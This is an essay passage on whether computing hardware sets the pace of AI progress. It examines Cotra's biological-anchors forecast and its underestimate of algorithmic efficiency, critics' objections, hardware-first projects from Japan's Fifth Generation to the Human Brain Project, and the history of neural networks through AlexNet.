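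Cotra next estimated the size of the network, measured in parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Existing designs performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input, and Cotra thought that 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would match human speed. Each parameter would then use 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra's central figure was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

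The training requirement then followed from

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and KPᵅ is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs, with K and α estimated from existing networks. H is the "horizon length", roughly how many subjective seconds the model must act before it can learn whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might wait years.

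The training estimate depends heavily on the horizon H, the length of each example. Suppose a model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁵ examples. If each lasts one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹ FLOP. If each lasts a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, it takes 3 × 10³⁸. Cotra's median estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on the horizon, which Cotra called the biggest source of uncertainty.

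Cotra added other reference points, or anchors, including the computation a brain does in one lifetime and the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, the anchors together received 90% of the probability, and 10% was set aside in case they were all much too low. The combined median was about 10³⁵ FLOP, according to a later article on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Cotra then projected how much money developers would spend, how fast computation would get cheaper and how fast better methods would reduce the requirement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

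Cotra's model is the most exact form of the claim that hardware is sufficient. Moravec had to trust that somebody would write the program, but Cotra's model relies on training to turn computation and data into software that people would not know how to write themselves. It still depends on researchers knowing what to train and having enough data. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, conceded on the blog Cold Takes that the forecast "acts as if" computing power were the only major obstacle, and that it probably isn't the only one.

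### The error in the forecast

By 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI well before 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander looked for the reason using John Crox's comparison of Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model with data Epoch AI had collected since. Cotra and Davidson had forecast spending and chip prices well, although they left out the lengthening of training runs. They had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's data showed a gain of about 200%, a tripling. Effective compute, which combines physical compute with these efficiency gains, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year.

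GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP was twelve orders of magnitude short of 10³⁵. At constant growth, the time needed to close such a gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor. Dividing the forecast 3.6 by 1.3 gives an implied growth of about 2.8-fold for physical compute, so one can correct each assumption separately:

| Assumptions | Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
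|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only efficiency corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

In a calculation starting from 2020, the crossing moves from about 2042 to about 2032, and nearly all of the change comes from efficiency. Cotra's published median was later than 2042 because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so its growth has to slow. When Crox put the new growth figures into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. It moved to about 2030 only after Crox also accounted for how much AI research 2024 systems could already automate, which lowered the estimated compute needed for full automation.

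Cotra based the efficiency figure mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet, the best such network of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra slowed the rate to a halving every two or three years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but cannot measure how far they are from transformative AI. Alexander thinks Cotra should have raised the rate instead. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, and later research found that methods advance up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

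Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. More time might not have helped much, because the only other systematic study she knew of, from 2013, suggested that the computing power needed for a given result halved every 13 to 36 months. Even halving every 13 months means efficiency grows by only about 90% a year. Later estimates, several of which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects, are mostly around three- or fourfold a year.

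This comparison tests how fast effective compute grew, but not whether 10³⁵ FLOP was the right target. Growing 10.7-fold a year for six years multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 million. That would put the best models of 2026 near 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, about a million times below the target. Yet those models can already do many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Either the abilities they still lack need vastly more compute, or the target was also too high.

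### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to forecast AI from hardware. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, he thought, and can't learn the other two from any amount of neuroscience. He compared the reasoning to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That conclusion is absurd because brains and computers use energy so differently, and he saw no reason to think they use computation any more similarly.

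He added that a skilled enough builder could manage with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to perform huge numbers of operations in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, so it can do some tasks with much less computation. This is compatible with Carlsmith's position, since he estimated how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed.

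Yudkowsky also tested the model on past cases. If better methods only halve the computing power needed every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. Language-model designs from before the transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. He found both implausible. The examples are persuasive because some old methods stop improving however much compute they get, and no single efficiency figure can describe that. Epoch AI estimated that the transformer was equivalent to a 10- to 50-fold increase in compute at large scale. This also suggests that a factor of two was too low, though GPT-2 was small by later standards.

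David Schneider-Joseph made a different argument that supports Yudkowsky, in a comment Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. He pointed out that Cotra had judged human designs to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide very little evidence about machine learning in 2020.

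Karnofsky's defence was that the anchors only put bounds on the date. If developers can one day afford to train a brain-sized network on year-long tasks, or even to repeat evolution, AI should be feasible by then, and a cheaper method would just bring it forward. This answers the complaint that nobody will build AI in Cotra's way. But such a bound allows AI to arrive decades earlier, so 2052 is a poor guide to when it is most likely to arrive.

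The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model's conclusion was mostly a restatement of its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since with enough growth even an absurdly expensive route to AI eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replied that the model is useful because it calculates when this happens, and that AI seems likely to arrive before the growth stops. But nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander credits nostalgebraist with seeing that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers.

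Yudkowsky expected a new kind of method to invalidate the calculation, but Alexander thinks none had appeared by early 2026. He considers the nearest candidate, the practice begun in 2024 of letting models reason at length before they answer, too small a change to count. He agrees with Yudkowsky that dates around 2050 were too late, because AI would come sooner if the current methods worked quickly or if researchers found better ones in the meantime.

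A published reply to Alexander disputes both points. Earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, while GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, and the reply attributes much of the recent progress to longer reasoning. That would be the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted, since it alters how computation produces ability. But longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive, so developers can't extend it indefinitely. It also depends on earlier growth in compute. Epoch AI observed that the same technique would probably have been useless on a model as small as GPT-2. The reply also rejects Alexander's defence that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, arguing that a procedure that yields absurd extremes gives little reason to trust its middle estimates.

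Another reader suggested that social pressure had determined the forecast date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep it respectable if the rate of algorithmic progress had been faster. Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten comments that the available evidence had left Cotra little freedom in choosing that rate. The reader pointed out that Cotra shortened the forecast in 2022 by changing about five other things, so the model could have produced an earlier date. Neither argument shows what Cotra would have done.

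### Did hardware set the pace?

The evidence partly supports the claim that hardware determines how fast AI improves. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute supplied about 54% of the yearly growth in effective compute, and better methods supplied the other 46%. Part of that 54% came from cheaper hardware, as computing power per dollar rose by roughly 35 to 60% a year, and the rest came from larger budgets and longer training runs. Companies increased their budgets because earlier models had worked, so the growth of compute was partly a result of progress in AI, not just a cause of it.

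The sufficiency claim predicted when AI would arrive better than it explained how. Shulman and Sandberg's version allowed two decades after brain-level computing became inexpensive, and AI has become very capable within that time, whether one counts from 2009 or 2020. But the argument relied on cheap machines giving thousands of people a chance to find the program for AI. The important systems came from a few companies that had computers thousands of times faster than a brain and used methods researchers had been developing for decades.

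The record rules out the strongest version of the claim, that AI follows promptly once anyone has a machine as fast as a brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2005 by Moravec's estimate and in 2008 by Carlsmith's, but AI did not promptly follow. Moravec had already conceded to Hanson that such a machine would not be enough by itself. He relied on an estimate of the brain's computing power because he had no successful AI method whose computing needs he could measure. Cotra did have such a method, and her forecast was wrong mainly because she underestimated how quickly people would improve it.

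## What came of powerful machines built before the methods?

Between 1982 and 2024, governments in Japan, the United States and Europe paid for computers intended for AI or for simulating brains, and expected researchers to work out the programs along the way. None of these projects produced a thinking machine. That counts against the sufficiency claim only if the machines were fast enough and many people could try different methods on them.

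### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build computers that could store large amounts of knowledge, draw conclusions from it and hold a conversation. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

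The planners chose logic programming as their method at the start. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, it can identify people's grandparents from a list of parents and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Each step is a logical inference, and the project's engineers designed computers to perform inferences quickly. The largest, PIM/p, had 512 processors and could make about 200 million inferences a second.

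Evaluators of the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project admired its engineering. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and the "enormous gains" from parallelism. The *ICOT Evaluation Report* credits ICOT, the project's research institute, with training a generation of engineers and managers. But the machines did not sell, and Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls the project a commercial failure that contributed to the theory of logic programming.

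The project shows that fast inference was not enough to produce AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether fast computers would have led researchers to a better method, because its hundred engineers had committed to logic programming before they built the machines.

### Strategic Computing

Fear of the Japanese project helped persuade Congress to fund an American one. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). The planned computers were meant to run ten billion instructions a second and to see, hear, speak and think like a person. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, estimated that intelligent software would need a thousand times more computing power to run in real time. He pictured the work as a pyramid, with chips at the bottom, then parallel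 computers, then AI programs, and machine intelligence at the top.

DARPA also promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning battles. All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The plan called for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second.

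DARPA paid two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general-purpose expert system that people could adapt to any subject. Neither succeeded. Teknowledge found it too difficult to make its components work together automatically. IntelliCorp's researchers each solved their own part of the problem, but nobody combined the parts. Both companies ended up writing customised systems for one client at a time.

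Besides computing speed, the work of writing rules was an obstacle. MYCIN, an expert system of the early 1970s, had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years, however fast the computer. This supports the researchers who told Hanson's generation that knowledge limited their programs more than processing power did. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that AI had not yet found any general principles, and that expert systems worked only through clever programming for narrow tasks. He told both companies to expect no further support once their contracts ended.

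*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, points out that computers eventually became far faster than the programme had planned, but expert systems still could not use the extra power. This is good evidence that the method was inadequate. The review adds that AI in the 1980s lacked both enough computing power and any method that could have used it.

Speech recognition went much better. DARPA had stopped funding it in 1976 for lack of progress, but by the 1980s researchers had statistical methods that improved with data. One kind of model estimated which speech sound a stretch of recorded audio probably represented. Another used counts of word sequences to estimate, for example, that "right" is likelier than "write" after "turn". Unlike expert systems, speech recognition had a method that could use faster machines, and it met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan.

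The self-driving vehicle had mixed results. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace, and steered by its own vision for 870 of them. DARPA later cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon University continued with its own research vehicles. The university's NavLab III used an ordinary Sparc laptop that had not come from the programme.

Roland and Shiman attribute part of the failure to management. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, and report that staff changed often and that vehicle builders had to start before the research they depended on had funding. According to the review, the managers hardly mattered because the technology was not ready. Speech and expert systems fared differently under the same managers, which supports the review's explanation. Better coordination might have produced a more useful vehicle, but it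 would not have supplied the missing principles.

### The Connection Machine

Strategic Computing's best-known computer began as a graduate student's attempt to build a machine that could think. In 1981 Danny Hillis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a computer for searching large networks of facts. An ordinary computer then had one processor, which fetched data from a separate memory one piece at a time. Hillis divided the memory into thousands of small pieces and gave each its own simple processor, so the processors could search all the pieces at once.

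The full machine had 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time. The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* describes how the designers put sixteen processors on each chip and linked the chips as a 12-dimensional hypercube. Just as each corner of an ordinary cube is joined to three others, each of the 4,096 chips was joined to twelve others, so a message could get from any chip to any other in at most twelve steps.

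DARPA paid $3 million for a prototype with a quarter of the full version's processors and had an option to buy the full version for $1.65 million more. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, raised another $16 million from private investors. It finished the full prototype ahead of schedule in 1985 and had sold about 150 machines, including later models, by 1994. Its 1987 model, the CM-2, could run at about 2,500 MIPS at full size.

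Moravec spent a 1992 sabbatical at the company and tried to run a robot program on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. The program combined sensor readings into a map of the robot's surroundings, so it had to keep realigning the grid of readings with the grid for the map. Each realignment sent data between processors, which spent much of their time waiting. Moravec told Hanson that he had tried about half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS, roughly a quarter of what that many processors, one-sixteenth of a full CM-2, should have delivered. The Sparc-2 workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done the same work for much less money and trouble.

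According to Moravec, other AI researchers had similar experiences, and the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. He had seen the same happen to other special-purpose computers for robot vision. Their hardware and programming tools took about five years to get working properly, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power more cheaply. Graphics processors later avoided this problem because revenue from video games paid for their development and the chips happened to suit neural networks.

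The Connection Machine found customers, but many wanted it for science and engineering, such as simulating fluid flow. *Final Report*, a history of Thinking Machines' early years, found that the company had "all but abandoned" its original focus on AI by its fourth model. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995) gives the usual explanation, that the end of the Cold War brought sudden cuts in science funding, but its subtitle says the company "never grasped the basics".

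Thinking Machines' customers are better evidence about AI than its bankruptcy, since a company can fail with a good machine. Researchers who simulated fluids already had equations to solve and could divide the work among thousands of processors. Hillis had hoped that AI researchers would do the same with knowledge, but they had no comparable account of how thinking works.

### Evolved and simulated brains

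Hugo de Garis hoped to avoid designing the programs. In the 1998 commentary with Hanson, Clemmensen described de Garis's project as an attempt to build an AI from Xilinx chips that simulate neurons. Users can reconfigure these chips' circuits after manufacture. De Garis, then at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, wanted his CAM-Brain Machine to evolve small neural networks by generating many variants, testing them and breeding from the best. Tens of thousands of these networks would form a brain of up to 75 million neurons, which would control a robot kitten.

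The machine could update more than 100 billion of its simple cells a second, but it never produced a brain for the kitten. Starlab, the Brussels laboratory to which de Garis had moved, went bankrupt in 2001. In principle, the project tested whether hardware could find the right designs by itself, but people still had to decide what each network should do and how to score its attempts. Nobody knew how to divide a kitten's behaviour into thousands of separate tasks.

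The neuroscientist Henry Markram took the opposite approach and tried to copy a working design, the brain. He founded the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. At the launch, Drug Discovery News' *Mapping the brain* reported that the partners would begin a detailed model of the human neocortex, the brain's largest part. Markram's team modelled the shapes, electrical behaviour and connections of individual neurons. The Swiss government funded the work until 2024.

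The Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* lists four successive supercomputers. The first, in 2005, ran at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the last, in 2018, at about 10¹⁵. The team finished an initial model of a small column of rat cortex in 2007 and a fuller reconstruction of rat brain tissue in 2015. By the end, it had modelled 70 million neurons, roughly the number in a mouse's brain and less than a thousandth of the number in a human's.

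The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defined success as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. The models represent average tissue, not any particular mouse, with simplified versions of the less-studied regions. They are useful for neuroscience, but they are far from a model of the human neocortex, and nobody had shown that they could think or learn as a mouse does.

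Markram also led the Human Brain Project in its early years, after the European Union launched it in 2013. He said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the original proposal, which aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project involved more than 500 scientists and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

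In 2014 Markram and his two fellow executives cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. Scientists protested in an open letter, and the project's board replaced the executives in 2015 and broadened the research again. The project later produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computer models for planning epilepsy surgery and a large platform for sharing data and tools, but it did not simulate a whole human brain.

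Critics blamed a lack of focus. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, told Nature that the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer. Yves Frégnac, who took part in the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the project for the European Commission, were much more favourable, but they too wrote that work on connecting the smallest parts of the brain to behaviour was still at an early stage.

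### Were the machines large enough?

The table roughly compares these machines with Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second. It treats instructions and FLOP as equal and generously counts each logical inference as a hundred instructions. It includes SpiNNaker, a computer at the University of Manchester that the Human Brain Project used to simulate neurons. SpiNNaker has just over a million processor cores, each able to run about 200 million instructions a second.

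| Machine | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 with 4,096 processors, on Moravec's program (1992) | 4 × 10⁷ | 2.5 million times slower |
| Full-sized CM-2 (1987) | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 40,000 times slower |
| Strategic Computing's planned machines (1983) | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 times slower |
| Fifth Generation's PIM/p (early 1990s) | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5,000 times slower |
| Blue Brain's first supercomputer (2005) | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 times slower |
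| SpiNNaker (2019) | 2 × 10¹⁴ | Twice as fast |
| Blue Brain's last supercomputer (2018) | 10¹⁵ | 10 times as fast |

A defender of the sufficiency claim can dismiss the projects of the 1980s because, by Moravec's estimate, Strategic Computing's machines would have been 10,000 times too slow even if the project had met its target. McCarthy's objection of 1976 still applies, though, since nobody had a program that gave intelligent answers even after a long wait. The defender can reply that people could hardly have found such a program on machines that slow, and we can't tell from these projects whether they would have found one on faster machines.

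The later machines were fast enough by Moravec's estimate, and Blue Brain's last supercomputer also matched Carlsmith's. But those estimates assume efficient software, and Markram chose a method that needs far more computation. Bostrom had estimated that simulating a human brain in Blue Brain's level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 20,000 times what the last machine could do. That machine would have needed five and a half hours to simulate one second of brain activity. That might be fast enough to watch neurons respond to a signal, but it would be far too slow to raise a simulated child.

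A faster computer would not have supplied the missing biology either. Nobody had mapped every connection in a mouse's brain, let alone a human's, so Blue Brain's researchers inferred the connections from samples and general rules. They also did not know which details matter for thought. In 2012, a team from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showed how little size alone achieves. On one of the world's fastest supercomputers, they simulated 530 billion simple neurons, about six times as many as a person has, 1,542 times slower than real time. They were testing a design for brain-inspired chips and had no wiring diagram that would have made the network think.

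The brain simulations are therefore good evidence that having a computer as powerful as a brain doesn't make intelligence easy to copy, but weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim, which requires only that somebody finds a method that works. While the Human Brain Project was still running, other researchers trained GPT-3 and ChatGPT with comparable or larger amounts of computing power and no detailed model of the brain.

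The sufficiency claim requires thousands of independent researchers to have cheap access to brain-equivalent machines, and none of the projects provided that. Strategic Computing came closest with MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips to researchers' own designs. By combining many designs in one batch, it could deliver a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its peak year, and Roland and Shiman count this kind of shared infrastructure among the programme's greatest successes. MOSIS let people test ideas about chips cheaply, but the AI researchers of the 1980s had no equally cheap way to test ideas that needed a brain's worth of computing power.

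## Why did neural networks wait until 2012?

The method behind neural networks came decades before computers that could make it work well. By 1989 researchers knew how to train networks with several layers and had a design suited to images. Most of the field lost interest in both until 2012, when a graduate student used two gaming graphics cards to train a much larger network of the same kind. If only faster computers had been missing, this is the best historical case for the claim that AI follows from hardware.

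### From one layer to several

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 had a single layer of adjustable connections. It multiplied each input by a connection strength, or weight, added up the results and output "yes" if the total passed a threshold. After an error, it shifted the weights slightly toward values that would have given the correct answer. Rosenblatt built it as a special-purpose analog computer, in which motors turned dials to set the weights.

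A single layer cannot learn some very simple rules, such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and interest in neural networks faded. Extra layers remove the limit, but Rosenblatt's procedure could not adjust the earlier ones, because nobody knows in advance what their outputs should be.

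Backpropagation solves that problem. It measures the error in the network's answer, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a slight change in each weight would change the error. It adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error, then repeats this with the next example. Several people invented the procedure independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. In their most persuasive example, which Hinton described on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, a small network learned from 104 facts about family trees. It came to represent each person by six numbers, some of which stood for nationality and generation, although nobody had supplied those categories.

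According to *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019), slow computers delayed even this step. Multiplication was so slow on early machines that researchers used units with only two possible outputs, which need only addition. Backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly, and LeCun thinks these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations a second. That may explain why backpropagation caught on in the 1980s, but much slower machines could have run a demonstration. In *ATTN/11* (2026), a programmer known as dbrll mentions having written a Fortran program that learns XOR by backpropagation on an IBM 1130, a computer from 1965. So someone could have answered the best-known objection to neural networks on a computer that was already four years old when Minsky and Papert published, though success on such a toy problem wouldn't have shown that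 the method would work on anything larger.

### Handwritten digits and a long decline

In 1989 LeCun, then at Bell Labs, used backpropagation to train a convolutional network, a type of network designed for images. In an ordinary network, each unit has separate connections to every part of the picture, so the network has to learn the same pen stroke separately in each position. A convolutional network slides one small detector, often five pixels square, across the whole image and uses the same weights everywhere. Later layers combine the strokes into larger shapes. LeCun's network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights. It learned to read handwritten zip-code digits by training on 7,291 small images, which took three days on a Sun workstation.

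The method was a commercial success. By the late 1990s, a system that LeCun's team had developed was reading 10% to 20% of cheques in the United States. But most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks by the mid-1990s. LeCun blames hardware, data and software. A typical research workstation ran at about 10⁷ FLOP/s, so even a simple network for reading characters could take weeks to train. Few subjects had large labelled datasets, and each laboratory had to write its own programming tools. Hinton recalled that vision researchers dismissed digit reading as "not real vision" and said the method would never cope with high-resolution photographs.

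Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM during this decline, in 1997. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Backpropagation trains it by passing the error back through every step, but the error usually fades to almost nothing along the way. The LSTM adds memory cells that can hold a value over many steps, with adjustable gates that control what enters and leaves them. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that it worked on small artificial problems, but Google did not use LSTMs on a large scale for speech recognition and translation until nearly twenty years later.

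### Graphics cards

Game makers created the market for the hardware that changed this. A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once, because a game has to work out the colours of millions of pixels. Training a neural network is largely a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers, which can also be split into many identical calculations. Hinton learned from a former student in about 2006 that GPUs would run his programs roughly thirty times as fast.

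In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used a GPU to train a network with 100 million weights in about a day, which would have taken an ordinary processor several weeks. They used layer-by-layer pretraining, a method Hinton and others introduced a few years earlier. The first layer learns to model unlabelled data, the second learns to model the output of the first, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network using a smaller set of labelled examples. Researchers thought they needed pretraining because backpropagation had done poorly on deep networks that started from random weights.

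In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, trained a plain network with many layers on a GPU, using only ordinary backpropagation. It misread just 0.35% of the digits in a standard test. They distorted the training images slightly on each pass, which gave the network a practically unlimited supply of new examples. A small re-run by cybertronai, with about a fiftieth of the compute, got 1.17% wrong with the distortions and about 2% without them. The network and the training method were both old, but the GPU made it practical to train on so many examples. In 2011, Cireşan's group used convolutional networks to win a traffic-sign recognition contest, making fewer errors than the human testers.

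### AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet, the dataset that brought neural networks to wide attention. It contained more than 15 million photographs from the web in about 22,000 categories, labeled by people Li paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, most of Li's colleagues thought it "ludicrously large". From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories and allowed programs five guesses per image.

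Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a convolutional network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had eight layers and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom in five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven such networks and failed on 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network failed on 18.2%.

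AlexNet was much closer to LeCun's 1989 network in design than in size. The older network needed about 64,000 multiply-and-add operations to classify an image, and about three times as many to learn from one. Its training presented 167,693 images, counting repeats, so the total was

64,000 × 2 × 3 × 167,693 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly eight million times as much. A mid-1990s workstation would have needed about 1,600 years to do it.

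| Year | Development | Machine | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Perceptron | Special-purpose analog computer | Not comparable |
| 1986 | Backpropagation becomes widely known | Early workstations | Approaching 10⁶ multiply-adds per second |
| 1989 | LeCun's convolutional network | Sun-4/260 workstation | 2.5 × 10⁵ FLOP/s achieved in training |
| 1997 | LSTM | Typical research workstation | 10⁷ FLOP/s |
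| 2009–2010 | Raina's and Cireşan's networks | One graphics card | Up to 10¹² FLOP/s |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Two gaming cards | 10¹² FLOP/s achieved in training |

Other people were close to the same result. Hinton told Mitchell that LeCun had realised a convolutional network could win the ImageNet contest, but none of the students and postdocs he asked would take it on. Hinton was reluctant until Sutskever pressed for it. Cireşan's group already had fast GPU programs for such networks. Once the GPUs and the dataset existed, the result didn't depend on one person's rare insight, which fits the sufficiency claim. But Krizhevsky's skill also mattered. Hinton thought his GPU code was much better than anyone else's, and with slower code the same network might have taken weeks to train.

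### Speed, data or small improvements?

Hinton gave his own diagnosis in *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, a set of lecture slides from January 2015. He wrote that researchers had drawn the wrong conclusions about why backpropagation failed in the 1980s, and listed four actual reasons:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
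3. Researchers set the starting weights "in a stupid way".
4. They used the wrong type of unit.

The second item closely matches the eight-million-fold difference between LeCun's training run and Krizhevsky's. The first is harder to check because AlexNet learned from about 165 times as many images as the 1989 network, but each image contained nearly 600 times as many numbers.

Hinton made this list after the method had succeeded, and his earlier explanation was different. According to the description of an earlier talk, Microsoft's *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, the problems were a shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights, and pretraining would solve both. AlexNet succeeded without pretraining, the layer-by-layer technique that had revived the field. So even Hinton, the leading advocate of neural networks, had not worked out how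 much of the problem more compute and labels would solve.

The last two items on Hinton's list are changes in method, though small ones. If the starting weights are too small, signals shrink as they pass through the layers, and if they are too large, the units get stuck at their extreme values. LeCun had already avoided this mistake in 1989 by scaling the starting weights to the number of inputs each unit received.

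The type of unit matters because backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit's response as it passes back through the layers. The usual S-shaped logistic unit has a slope of at most ¼, so after five layers the slopes alone shrink the signal to at most (¼)⁵, or about a thousandth. Krizhevsky used rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged, so their slope is 1 whenever they are active. In a test on small images, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with an older kind of S-shaped unit. A sixfold speedup equals about four years of hardware progress if computers double in speed every eighteen months.

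AlexNet also needed dropout, which Hinton's group had just invented. With 60 million weights, a network can memorise 1.2 million pictures instead of learning what they have in common. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network sees a training image, so no unit can rely on particular other units. At test time all the units are active, with their outputs halved. AlexNet memorised too much without dropout, although using it made training take about twice as many steps.

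Researchers could have written down either idea without a fast computer. But a researcher in 1990 would have had trouble seeing why they mattered, because networks then had few layers through which an error signal could fade and rarely had millions of weights.

### The 1989 network in 2022

Andrej Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets*, separated some of these causes by rebuilding LeCun's digit reader. Training that had originally taken three days took about 90 seconds on his laptop, a nearly 3,000-fold speed-up. The original images have been lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection. His baseline did slightly better than the original network. He then tried changes that nobody had used in 1989.

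| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's network, as published in 1989 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rebuilt network | 82 | 4.09% |
| Same network, seven times as much data | 54 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, original amount of data | 32 | 1.59% |
| Modern methods and more data | 24 | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, more data alone removed about a third, and the two together removed about 70%. Among the methods, a better optimiser (the rule that decides how far to move each weight) reduced the errors from 87 to 72. Shifting the training images by a pixel in random directions then reduced them to 43, and adding dropout with rectified linear units reduced them to 32.

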